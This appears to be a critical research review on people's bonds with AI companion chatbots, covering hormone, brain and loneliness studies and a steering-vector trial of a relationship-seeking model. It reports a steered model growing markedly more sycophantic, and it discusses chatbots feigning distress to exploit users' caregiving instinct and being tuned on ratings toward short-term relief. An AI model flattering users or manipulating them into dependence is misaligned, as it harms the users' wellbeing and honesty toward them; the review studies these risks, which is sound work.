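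*Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025) has a better control because it compares an empathetic on-screen "digital human" with a neutral one. Almost all the measures of heart rate variability differed between the two, and skin conductance rose more with the empathetic version. The researchers suggest that people found it more joyful and engaging. However, joy and unease can both raise skin conductance, and people may have talked more to the empathetic version. Still, this is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that a chatbot's emotional manner causes a bodily response.

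In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people argued aloud with a chatbot that took the opposite side on topics they cared about. The chatbot could adapt its persuasion to their heart rate and pupil size, which a headset recorded. The experimenter mentioned the sensing only before the third of four conversations. The study bears on the third step towards exploitation because a system like this could select cues for their effect during a conversation. It doesn't show that anyone bonded with the chatbot.

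### Bad news from a supposed AI physician

The main cortisol experiment didn't involve a working AI. Mayer, Swysen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations*, had 163 healthy people act as patients in Heidelberg in 2022. A "physician" told them they might have Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, and then that a genetic test had confirmed it. Participants knew beforehand that this was a role-play.

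The team randomly assigned participants to a human physician in person, a human on video, a text chatbot or a spoken avatar. It told the last two groups that an autonomous AI would run the consultation, but a hidden researcher chose the replies from a script. Each participant gave five saliva samples.

| Consultation | Average stress rating | How credible the situation felt | Fall in cortisol compared with in person |
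|---|---|---|---|
| Human in person | 63.3 | 47.9 | Comparison group |
| Human on video | 63.7 | 45.3 | No clear difference (p = .713) |
| Supposed AI, text | 51.1 | 45.0 | No clear difference (p = .170) |
| Supposed AI, spoken avatar | 53.0 | 31.9 | Faster (p = .046) |

Cortisol fell in every group. Mayer and colleagues pooled the two human groups and compared them with the two AI groups, also pooled. Contrary to their prediction, cortisol fell faster with the supposed AI (p = .009), and people reported less stress. The pooled result remained after adjustment for age, sex, caffeine and similar factors, but the avatar's separate effect was no longer significant (p = .107).

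The bad news produced no visible rise, so the steady fall suggests that people arrived tense and then settled. The experiment therefore mostly shows how quickly they relaxed. They may have relaxed faster with the "AI" because they felt less judged, which would mean they treated it as less of a social partner, nearly the opposite of bonding with it.

They may also have taken the AI consultations less seriously. People who found the situation more credible generally reported more stress, and the avatar seemed the least credible, although the differences between groups weren't significant. Lower stress also wasn't clearly a benefit. The text chatbot group correctly answered 86% of multiple-choice questions about what the physician had told them, compared with 96% for the video group.

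### Brain scans

Searches of PubMed and arXiv also found no functional brain imaging, which tracks activity rather than anatomy, of people attached to chatbots. The closest work is an anatomical study by Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026), *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain*. They scanned the brains of 222 students and asked how often the students used chatbots for practical and for emotional purposes. Students who used chatbots more often for emotional purposes had less grey matter in a region that included part of the left temporal lobe and the amygdala. They also reported slightly more depression (correlation of 0.19) and social anxiety (0.15).

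The team scanned each student once, so the study can't show that chatbots changed anyone's brain. Students with these traits may instead turn to chatbots more. Only about 7% of the sample often used chatbots for emotional needs, so the study provides little evidence about people in committed relationships with a companion app.

In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), researchers recorded brain activity in 23 children aged five and six as they told stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and with both. When children were alone with the chatbot, the more they thought it could perceive, the more activity they had in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in judging others' intentions. But in an exploratory analysis, children with more activity there also felt more scared by the end, which suggests, as with Pepper, that people can treat a machine as having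 a mind without finding it comforting.

A suitable method for studying attached users already exists. For *Six types of loves differentially recruit reward and social cognition brain areas*, researchers scanned people while short stories evoked love for a partner, their children, friends, strangers, pets or nature. Closer relationships produced stronger activity in the brain's reward system. Brain regions involved in understanding others responded more strongly to love for pets in pet owners than in people without pets. Researchers could test for a similar difference between companion app users and non-users by adding a story about a chatbot.

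### Why a voice might matter

Most chatbot conversations are typed, and an older experiment with human partners suggests that text may affect hormones less than speech does. In *Instant messages vs. speech* (Seltzer, Prososki and colleagues, 2011), 68 girls aged 7 to 12 took a children's version of the Trier stress test. Each girl then spent 15 minutes with her mother in person, on the phone with her, instant messaging her, or resting alone. The researchers measured cortisol in saliva and oxytocin in urine.

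Half an hour after the stress test, cortisol was below its starting level in girls who had heard their mothers in person or by phone. It was above that level in girls who had messaged their mothers, and about as high as in girls who had no contact. Oxytocin was highest in the two groups that heard their mothers, and similar in the messaging and no-contact groups.

Seltzer and colleagues conclude that the sound of a familiar voice, rather than the words, comforted the girls. The mothers' messages were warm enough ("I am sure you did great!"), but they may have failed to comfort the girls for reasons other than the missing voice. Many girls typed much faster than their mothers and may have grown impatient waiting for replies, and they may not have been used to texting their mothers when upset. The groups were also small, and the test statistics imply that the analyses covered only 54 or 55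 of the 68 girls.

The oxytocin result is also hard to reconcile with the stress explanation of the PARO findings. If relief from stress lowers oxytocin, the comforted girls should have had less of it, but they had more. Their age, their relationship with the person comforting them, and measuring oxytocin in urine rather than saliva could each explain the difference, but no experiment has separated these possibilities.

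The finding would carry over to a chatbot with a synthetic voice only if, among other things, the voice itself mattered, rather than the mothers' slow typing. A chatbot types instantly, so if slow typing was the problem, its text might comfort people well.

The effect would also have to hold with a different speaker. These girls heard one of the most familiar voices in their lives, and no group talked to a kind stranger. If a gentle tone is enough, a synthetic voice could work the first time someone hears it, but if the voice must be familiar, users might need months with it, or the company would have to clone a loved one's voice. Adults would also have to respond as these girls did, even though they know that a machine is speaking.

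Kambara, Mitsuishi and Harada (2024), in *Does the presence of a friend reduce cardiovascular response to stress*, found that students' blood pressure recovered better from a stressful task when a friend was present, including on Zoom, than when they were alone. So real company can affect the body through a screen. The review *Physiological Responses to Virtual Reality‐Based Stress Regulation and Relaxation Interventions* describes an earlier experiment with 56 students in which simulated company did less. After a stressful task, students supported by a computer-controlled figure had higher heart rates than those supported by a real person, as did students with no support. But the computer-controlled figure did no worse than one that represented a real person, and its answers were pre-programmed, so a current voice chatbot might do better.

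Mayer and colleagues included both a speaking and a typing "AI", but their cortisol analysis compared each with the in-person physician and didn't compare the two with each other. A direct test of the effect of voice would give stressed people the same supportive words from a chatbot as text, in a flat synthetic voice, and in a warm one.

### The attachment and caregiving argument

Some researchers think chatbots engage people's bonding systems very strongly even without a voice or a body. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of companion apps show all four signs of attachment:

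- **Seeking closeness.** Fourteen interviewed users of the companion app Replika talked to it daily. In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.
- **Distress at separation.** After Replika removed a sexual role-play feature, users' Reddit posts became sadder, and some described the loss of the companion they had known.
- **Turning to it for comfort.** Users report emotional relief, and some trials find short-term drops in loneliness.
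- **Using it as a secure base.** Students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university. De Freitas considers this the most tentative of the four.

De Freitas calls these companions "hyper attachment" objects because they combine features that other attachment figures usually offer only in part. They are always available, respond to users and validate them, seem to understand, and don't judge. A friend may be asleep or may disagree, and a celebrity doesn't reply to a fan.

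The Replika episode is the strongest evidence of attachment. The app still worked, yet some users mourned and wanted the old persona back, which suggests they were attached to a particular companion. Distress was greater among users who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner, which suggests the reaction wasn't only about losing a feature. The other evidence is weaker because different studies support different signs of attachment, so they don't show that the same users display all four. Feeling close to a chatbot also isn't the same as seeking it out when frightened.

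De Freitas's second argument is that a chatbot can trigger people's caregiving system, which motivates them to protect others who seem distressed, by appearing lonely or hurt. A user who wants to leave must then give up a source of comfort and also abandon someone who seems to need them. De Freitas predicts that more attached users will find such appeals harder to resist, and that people who feel responsible for a chatbot will spend less time with others because they will give it care they would have given to people.

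This is a plausible route to exploitation, since an operator can profit from a chatbot's simulated distress while leaving the user worse off. It isn't unique to chatbots, though. De Freitas's comparison table lists pets and people as eliciting care too, and LOVOT's makers advertise its appeal to the desire to nurture. The evidence comes from surveys, posts and behaviour, with no hormone or brain data. Oxytocin's role in maternal behaviour is a good reason to test whether caring for a chatbot triggers a hormonal response, but it doesn't show that such a response occurs.

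### How the AI label changes closeness

People feel less close to a conversation partner when they think it is an AI. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues tested this in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), using the Fast Friends procedure, in which two strangers answer increasingly personal questions. In their experiments, 492 German students typed answers and read a partner's replies, some written by people and others by PaLM 2, a Google language model that had invented student characters. Participants rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant a closer relationship.

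When all the students believed their partner was human, the AI's replies to personal questions produced more closeness than the human replies (4.48 against 3.85). For small talk, the difference wasn't significant. The AI's answers contained more words about emotions, relationships and the self, and students felt closer to partners who used more of them. But the answers to the personal questions came from only six human partners and six invented ones, so the human group may just have included some reserved people.

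Students felt closer to their partner when told it was human than when told it was an AI, whether a human or an AI had written the replies. Average closeness was 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label. Closeness still rose by about one point over the conversation when students believed they were talking to an AI.

The article's title also says that the AI did better "only when labelled as human". The data don't establish this, because the test of whether the AI's advantage depended on the label wasn't significant (p = .155). They do show that a label can reduce closeness without preventing it.

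The researchers had also prepared every reply in advance, so no person or machine read what the students wrote. The students still felt closer to their supposed partner. Fifteen minutes of apparent openness can therefore produce a feeling of closeness without a real partner, which is a reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of a bond.

The brain's response to feedback also depends on its supposed source. Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026), in *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, recorded electrical brain activity in 40 people while they received judgements of their personality. The judgements were random, but the team attributed them to another participant, to ChatGPT or to a fictional "conscious" AI. A brain response linked to emotional evaluation was larger for the supposed human than for ChatGPT (effect size 0.38). An earlier response,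 linked to attention, was slightly larger for the "conscious" AI than for ChatGPT, especially in people who believed the claim about its consciousness. If that last result holds up, a company could strengthen people's reactions to a chatbot just by suggesting that it is conscious.

### What self-report can show about the body

Most evidence about bonds with chatbots comes from asking users how they feel. One trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), measured separation distress by asking people to rate how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Such ratings are a reasonable measure of sadness but a poor guide to hormone levels.

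Stress research shows that people's reports of how they feel are a poor guide to their bodies' responses. Campbell and Ehlert (2012), in *Acute psychosocial stress*, reviewed experiments with the Trier stress test, which reliably raises both cortisol and reported stress. According to *Coping with Stress in Athletes*, only about a quarter of the studies found a significant correlation between the two. Many of the studies were probably too small to detect a modest correlation, so the link may be stronger than it appears. But a researcher couldn't infer one person's cortisol from how stressed they said they were. The students in the Zoom experiment reported feeling much the same with or without a friend, although their blood pressure recovered differently.

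Some writers nevertheless treat questionnaires as evidence about the brain. *Positive psychology 4.0* says that a scale measuring attachment to AI reveals bonds engaging "the same neural architectures as human attachment". People's answers about AI had dimensions of anxiety and avoidance, as their answers about human relationships do. This shows that people describe the two kinds of relationship in similar terms. They could do so whether or not the same brain systems were involved, and finding out would require brain scans.

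Self-report is much better evidence of attachment than of a physiological response, because users can say whether they turn to a particular chatbot when they are frightened or grieve when it changes.

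## Do chatbots reduce loneliness?

People usually feel less lonely straight after talking to a chatbot. Trials that measured loneliness again weeks later mostly found no lasting benefit. In the largest of these trials, people who talked to an AI every day ended up lonelier than people who carried on as usual. Much of the disagreement between studies is due to when researchers measured loneliness and what they compared the chatbot with.

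Psychologists define loneliness as a gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want, so someone can live alone without being lonely. Because loneliness is a feeling, questionnaires can measure it fairly directly. Many of these trials use a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, whose shortest form covers lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. Researchers can ask people how lonely they feel right now or in general, and a good chat could easily change the first answer without changing the second.

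### Relief after 15 minutes

The main evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes in one of five ways and rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale. The chatbot, Jessie, ran on a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with instructions to be creative and very talkative.

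| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie, believing it was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The team concludes that talking to a person was the only activity that relieved loneliness as well as the chatbot did, which slightly overstates the evidence. Loneliness fell significantly after people used the chatbot but not after they watched YouTube. As with the dogs and wolves, that doesn't show that the two activities differ in effect. The reported test statistics imply that if they worked equally well, a gap this large would still appear about 12% of the time.

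The human comparison is just as imprecise. Talking to a person could have been six or seven points better or worse than talking to Jessie, a margin as large as the effect. The human partner was also another paid participant. In Proctor and colleagues' heart-monitoring experiment, human conversation reduced loneliness more than a chatbot did. The firmest result here is that chatting with Jessie was better than sitting alone with nothing to do, which made people lonelier.

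To find out why the chatbot helped, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether it made people feel heard. Feeling heard means sensing that someone understands your thoughts and feelings and responds with attention, empathy and respect. They randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all running on the newer GPT-4:

- **A companion.** This was Jessie again, with instructions to be caring and friendly.
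- **An assistant.** It helped with any topic but offered no emotional responses.
- **A restricted chatbot.** It did only grammar, unit conversion and basic arithmetic, and declined everything else.

Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't fall with the restricted chatbot. People's ratings of feeling heard averaged 71 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the restricted chatbot. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard explained more of the link between chatbot type and the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's perceived competence did.

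This is good evidence that a caring chatbot relieves loneliness more than a businesslike one, but weaker evidence that feeling heard is the reason, because the team varied the chatbot's whole manner rather than that one feeling. For example, the companion had a human name and displayed "Jessie is writing" while people waited, whereas the other two chatbots displayed a notice about processing a request. People who already felt better may also have judged the chatbot to be a better listener.

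Loneliness barely rose among people who spent 15 minutes with a chatbot that refused most requests, so any irritation it caused doesn't explain the gap. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version published in the Journal of Consumer Research, describes the relief as momentary and finds that distraction and self-disclosure don't fully explain it.

### Whether the relief lasts

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment. One group talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. The control group didn't talk to Jessie and rated their loneliness once a day. This version of Jessie remembered earlier conversations and checked in with anyone who had been silent for two minutes.

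Loneliness fell after the chat on each of the seven days, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average. After chatting, people were also less lonely than the controls, and the difference was significant on four days. The team takes this as evidence that the chatbot consistently reduces loneliness over a week.

The ratings taken before each chat are a better test of lasting change. If the benefit had carried over, people should have arrived at each session less lonely than the controls. Their average before chatting was 36.6, while the controls averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. So the relief seems to have worn off by the next day. Loneliness drifted downwards over the week in both groups. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research, also describes the effect as temporary without longer-term engagement.

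A team led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia tested directly for lasting changes in loneliness. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the team randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another new student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Sam was instructed to listen, validate feelings and show care. The students filled in the loneliness scale before the trial and again on day 15.

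404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in students who texted a peer and about 2% in those who texted a chatbot named Sam. Over the two weeks, Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, though students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling.

This result counts against the idea that feeling heard is enough to reduce loneliness. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, yet only the humans reduced loneliness. Li suggests that people also need to give support. The students expressed more empathy towards a human partner than towards Sam, and Li thinks this exchange of empathy makes people feel that they matter.

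But other differences between the groups could explain the result. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before texting. They could also become real friends, and a third of the participants in that group exchanged contact details at the end. Meeting a potential friend on campus could make a student feel less lonely, largely independent of the texting. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, so there was limited room for improvement.

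*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health, which covers belonging and satisfaction with relationships. A month-long British trial of a relationship-seeking chatbot also found no effect on psychosocial health.

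The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after one and two weeks, but not after three. Using the chatbot may have reminded people of what they were missing, or the difference may have been a passing fluctuation.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with friends and family (correlation of 0.71 by the last day), but their scores on the social health scale showed no such pattern. Even sincere testimonials from enthusiastic users are therefore weak evidence that an app has improved their social lives.

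### When AI use made people lonelier

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) report a much larger trial they ran in France. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 12,365 adults took part. The researchers asked half of them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual.

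People assigned to the conversations rated them as pleasant, but became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the controls. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, which could be small. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), Fréget and colleagues calculated that 8,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Nobody would notice a change that small in a friend, but it could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

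The plan also described two ways the conversations might do harm. Talking about problems every day might encourage people to dwell on them, and a convenient AI might replace human company. The researchers added that an AI could side with users in their conflicts and reinforce their grievances. After the trial, Fréget gave Fortune a similar explanation, saying that someone might come away "slightly less inclined to go out, call somebody".

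The trial can't show which of these happened, because its control group had no comparable task. Reflecting on personal matters for a month might make people lonelier whether they talk to an AI, talk to a person or write in a notebook. A control group that wrote about the same topics would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the reflection.

A trial from Stanford points in the same direction, although it involved very little emotional conversation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely (coefficient −0.10, p = .03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

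In this sample, 84.4% of participants mostly used AI for productivity. People who went without AI reported asking others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to it. Asking a colleague to look over a letter may lead to having lunch together, and people miss that chance when they ask ChatGPT instead. If this is the mechanism, AI can make people lonelier even if they don't bond with it.

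The effect was still there two weeks after people had their AI back (−0.16, p = .02), which is a little surprising. They may have kept up the contacts they had made. But participants knew they had given up AI for two weeks, and those who expected the break to do them good may have answered accordingly.

### Heavy use and small social networks

Another large trial compared different ways of using ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person a type of conversation: personal, non-personal or on any topic of their choice.

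People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Those who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent. This fits the suggestion that regular personal reflection contributed to the French result. All the effects on loneliness were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

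Even these comparisons aren't purely randomised, because the analysis adjusts for how long people used ChatGPT each day. The assigned mode affected that time, which was 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can distort the comparison between groups.

In Fang and colleagues' month-long study, loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, and so did socialising. But everyone used a chatbot, so the researchers can't say whether the chatbot caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

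News coverage has often focused instead on the finding that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The study did not assign anyone to heavy use, so heavy use may not have caused these outcomes. The analysis accounts for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who goes through a breakup in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. The same caution applies to the finding that the advantages of voice faded with heavy use.

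Following people for longer gives a better idea of whether loneliness or turning to AI for companionship comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. According to PsyPost, 2,149 people completed at least one of the four surveys and 979 completed all of them.

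When people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to report more emotional isolation later. When they felt less socially connected, they tended to use chatbots more later. Loneliness and chatbot use could therefore increase each other. However, chatbot use predicted later isolation only on a single-question measure. It didn't significantly predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could be causing both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

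Companion apps may affect people with few friends differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters. Among people with small offline social networks, those who used the app more intensely tended to have lower well-being. The link was strongest when companionship was their main reason for using it. Users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful scored well on well-being.

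The survey also shows that a study sorting users by their stated motive would misclassify many people who rely on a chatbot for company. Just under 12% of respondents gave companionship as their main motive, but about half described their chatbots in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". More than 80% of the chat sessions that 244 users donated were mainly about emotional or social support.

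In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) contacted 1,182 Character.AI users about a year after first surveying them, and 439 responded. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The app may have displaced human company, or people who lost touch with friends and felt worse may have turned to the app afterwards. The order is uncertain because all three measurements came from the same follow-up survey. Engagement a year earlier didn't directly predict later well-being once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and chatbot use at the follow-up.

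### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Length | Comparison | When people rated loneliness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one chat | 15 minutes | A person, YouTube or nothing | Immediately afterwards | Less lonely than before |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily chats | 1 week | Only answering questions | Immediately after each chat | Less lonely on most days |
| UBC | 2 weeks | A human peer or a journal | Day 15 | No better than the journal |
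| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | Weekly | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | About day 28 | Lonelier |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks without AI | One day without AI | Over the following month | Less lonely without AI |

The results at the top of this table differ from the rest mostly because of when people were asked. The positive results come from people who had just finished chatting, while the others come from people looking back over days or weeks. Both can be true, since a person can feel better after every chat without being less lonely at the end of the month.

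The choice of control group matters nearly as much. Chatbots seem effective compared with 15 minutes of doing nothing, which itself made people lonelier, but unremarkable compared with word games or a journal, which also give people something to do each day. The French controls lived their normal lives, which for most people include dinners and phone calls that a daily AI conversation might replace. That comparison is the most useful for deciding whether to take up an AI companion, although it can't show which part of the activity caused the harm.

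The trials also differ greatly in size. The French team calculated that its trial could reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The same calculation gives about 0.4 for the UBC and Replika trials, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's starting loneliness. Those two trials could easily have missed a harm as small as the French trial might have found. The underlying effect may therefore be the same even if a trial of a few hundred people reports "no effect" and one of 12,000 reports "a harmful effect", because the larger trial measures it more precisely.

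People in a study may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues are vulnerable to this because someone who rates their loneliness, talks to a caring chatbot and then rates it again can probably work out the purpose. The team partly addressed this with an experiment in which 713 people answered the loneliness questions only at the end. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to Jessie and 36.9 among those who had used the restricted chatbot. In the 15-minute and week-long experiments, people also got more relief than they or others had predicted, which suggests they weren't just reporting what they expected.

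Demand effects seem a less likely explanation for the French result. Participants asked to talk to an AI every day might expect the researchers to hope for a benefit, and they did say they enjoyed the conversations. But many people have heard that chatbots are bad for them, and participants reported their own dinners and social contacts.

None of these trials randomly assigned committed users of companion apps to continue or stop. They recruited students, online survey-takers and ChatGPT users, and those told to chat every day hadn't necessarily wanted to. The French participants could choose which AI to use, but not whether to talk to one. A lonely person who seeks out a companion might benefit more than these volunteers did, and Sasin reports that relief was greater in lonelier people. But that person might also be harmed more if the app replaces the few friends they have. The Character.AI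 surveys cover such users but can't establish cause and effect.

Outdated technology probably doesn't explain the lack of lasting benefit. The UBC chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model by current standards, and a better one might help more. But participants in the French trial used AI tools of their choice in 2026 and did worse than the controls.

### Older people and robots

Most of these participants were students or working-age adults with other people around them. Dunn, the senior researcher on the UBC trial, told UBC that AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly.

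The evidence on whether chatbots reduce loneliness is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues cite two reviews in which robot pets and some other technologies did not significantly reduce loneliness, along with three more promising studies of older adults. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older people interacted with an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness, but describes no comparison group. People often join such programmes when they are at their loneliest, so some would have improved anyway. Programme staff may also visit or phone participants, which could itself reduce loneliness. The planned RoSELL trial of LOVOT in long-term care should be more informative because it has a control group.

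Even an hour of relief may be worth having for someone who can't easily leave home. If nobody was going to visit, the robot isn't replacing human company.

### Relief without lasting benefit

Temporary relief from loneliness isn't in itself exploitation. We don't fault aspirin for easing a headache without curing its cause. The concern with chatbots is that the relief may keep users from noticing a loss.

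The French participants enjoyed their conversations but reported that their lives got slightly worse. Someone in that position would probably give the app five stars, because a pleasant chat is easier to notice than a dinner with a friend that never happened. A company that relied on ratings and return visits would conclude that its product was working. If it then trained the chatbot on those signals, it could select for responses that bring relief and never learn about the harm.

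Companies also have a commercial incentive to ease loneliness only temporarily, because users who were cured of it might leave. Replika promises in its App Store listing to make users feel "HEARD", the feeling that De Freitas and colleagues link to relief. None of this shows that a company has deliberately kept its users lonely, and the trials didn't test for that.

The trials offer some evidence that people are not strongly drawn to keep using chatbots. Four weeks after the Replika experiment ended, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion, according to De Freitas. In the UBC trial, students were more likely to keep texting a human partner than to keep texting Sam. However, researchers assigned these people to a chatbot, so the results may not apply well to people who download a companion because they want one.

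If Li is right that chatbots fail to reduce loneliness because users can't give anything back, companies could make chatbots seem to need support. That might make the relief last longer. It would also appeal to users' caregiving instinct, which De Freitas expects to make a chatbot harder to leave.

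## A month with a chatbot tuned to seek a relationship

The loneliness trials compared chatbots with people, journals and word games, so most of them can't show which features of a chatbot make people want more of it. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested one likely feature, warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, released in December 2025, they made a single language model more or less warm and had people talk to it every weekday for a month.

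People who talked to the warmer versions were sadder when the conversations ended and said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. But they enjoyed the chats slightly less as the weeks went by, and their mental health was no better than that of people who talked to the colder versions. The team sees early signs of dependence in this combination. The data show that warmth increases self-reported attachment, but they are much weaker evidence of dependence.

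### How a steering vector sets the dose

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through dozens of layers. Adding a particular list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can make the model's replies more flattering, formal or affectionate.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a simple way to find a vector for a trait by recording a model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, then taking the difference. Kirk and colleagues instead learned their vector by training. They used AI models to write thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies showed humour, personality and simulated emotion, claimed lived experience, or signalled investment in the user. The team then adjusted the vector, without changing the model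 itself, until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

Steering changes the activations at one layer from h to h + λv, where v is the vector and the multiplier λ (lambda) is the dose. A dose of 0 leaves the model unchanged, +1 adds the full vector, and −1 subtracts it. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. Steering requires access to a model's internal workings, so the team used an open model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B.

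Instructing the chatbot to be warm or cold would have been easier than steering it, but users can persuade a chatbot to ignore its instructions. When simulated users asked instructed models to be less friendly, the models' relationship-seeking scores dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale. Models steered at +1.5 or −1.5 shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, the trial used weaker doses, and the unsteered model was as easy to sway as the instructed ones, so some participants on the half doses may have been able to change how their chatbot behaved.

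Braun (2025) reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering vectors are effective on average but unreliable for many behaviours. Kirk and colleagues tested theirs on 297 people before the main trial. Participants' ratings of how warm, sociable and humanlike the model seemed rose steadily as the steering got stronger, while its replies stayed about equally clear.

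The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Its score on an automated test of this rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. People on the higher doses probably met a chatbot that was both friendlier and more agreeable, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

### The month of conversations

The team recruited 2,028 UK adults from an online panel, matched to the census for age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,996 completed at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the month. A third of the sample had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

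Each person talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, between April and June 2025. The team randomly assigned three things:

- **Dose.** Each person had one of the five multipliers for the whole month.
- **Topic.** Some people discussed personal matters such as health, work and relationships. Others debated UK policy with a chatbot that had instructions to argue in favour of each proposal.
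- **Memory.** Some chatbots received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, while others started afresh each day.

In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same panel had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, and 1,303 of them answered a second survey about a month later. Their results provide a rough baseline for measuring what a month of daily use adds. The team didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, and someone who signs up for 20 conversations may differ from someone who signs up for one.

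Most of the main results compare people on the two warm doses with people on the two cold ones. The month-long trial had no group that went without AI, so it can show the effects of warmth but not of chatbot use itself.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. People usually want what they like, but wanting can persist after liking fades, as in a smoker who craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them. If a chatbot had this effect, users would keep returning to it even as they enjoyed it less and less.

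Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which they assessed every Friday by asking people how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". All ratings in the table run from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm doses minus cold doses | Over the month |
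|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +5.44 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) | Gap did not change significantly |
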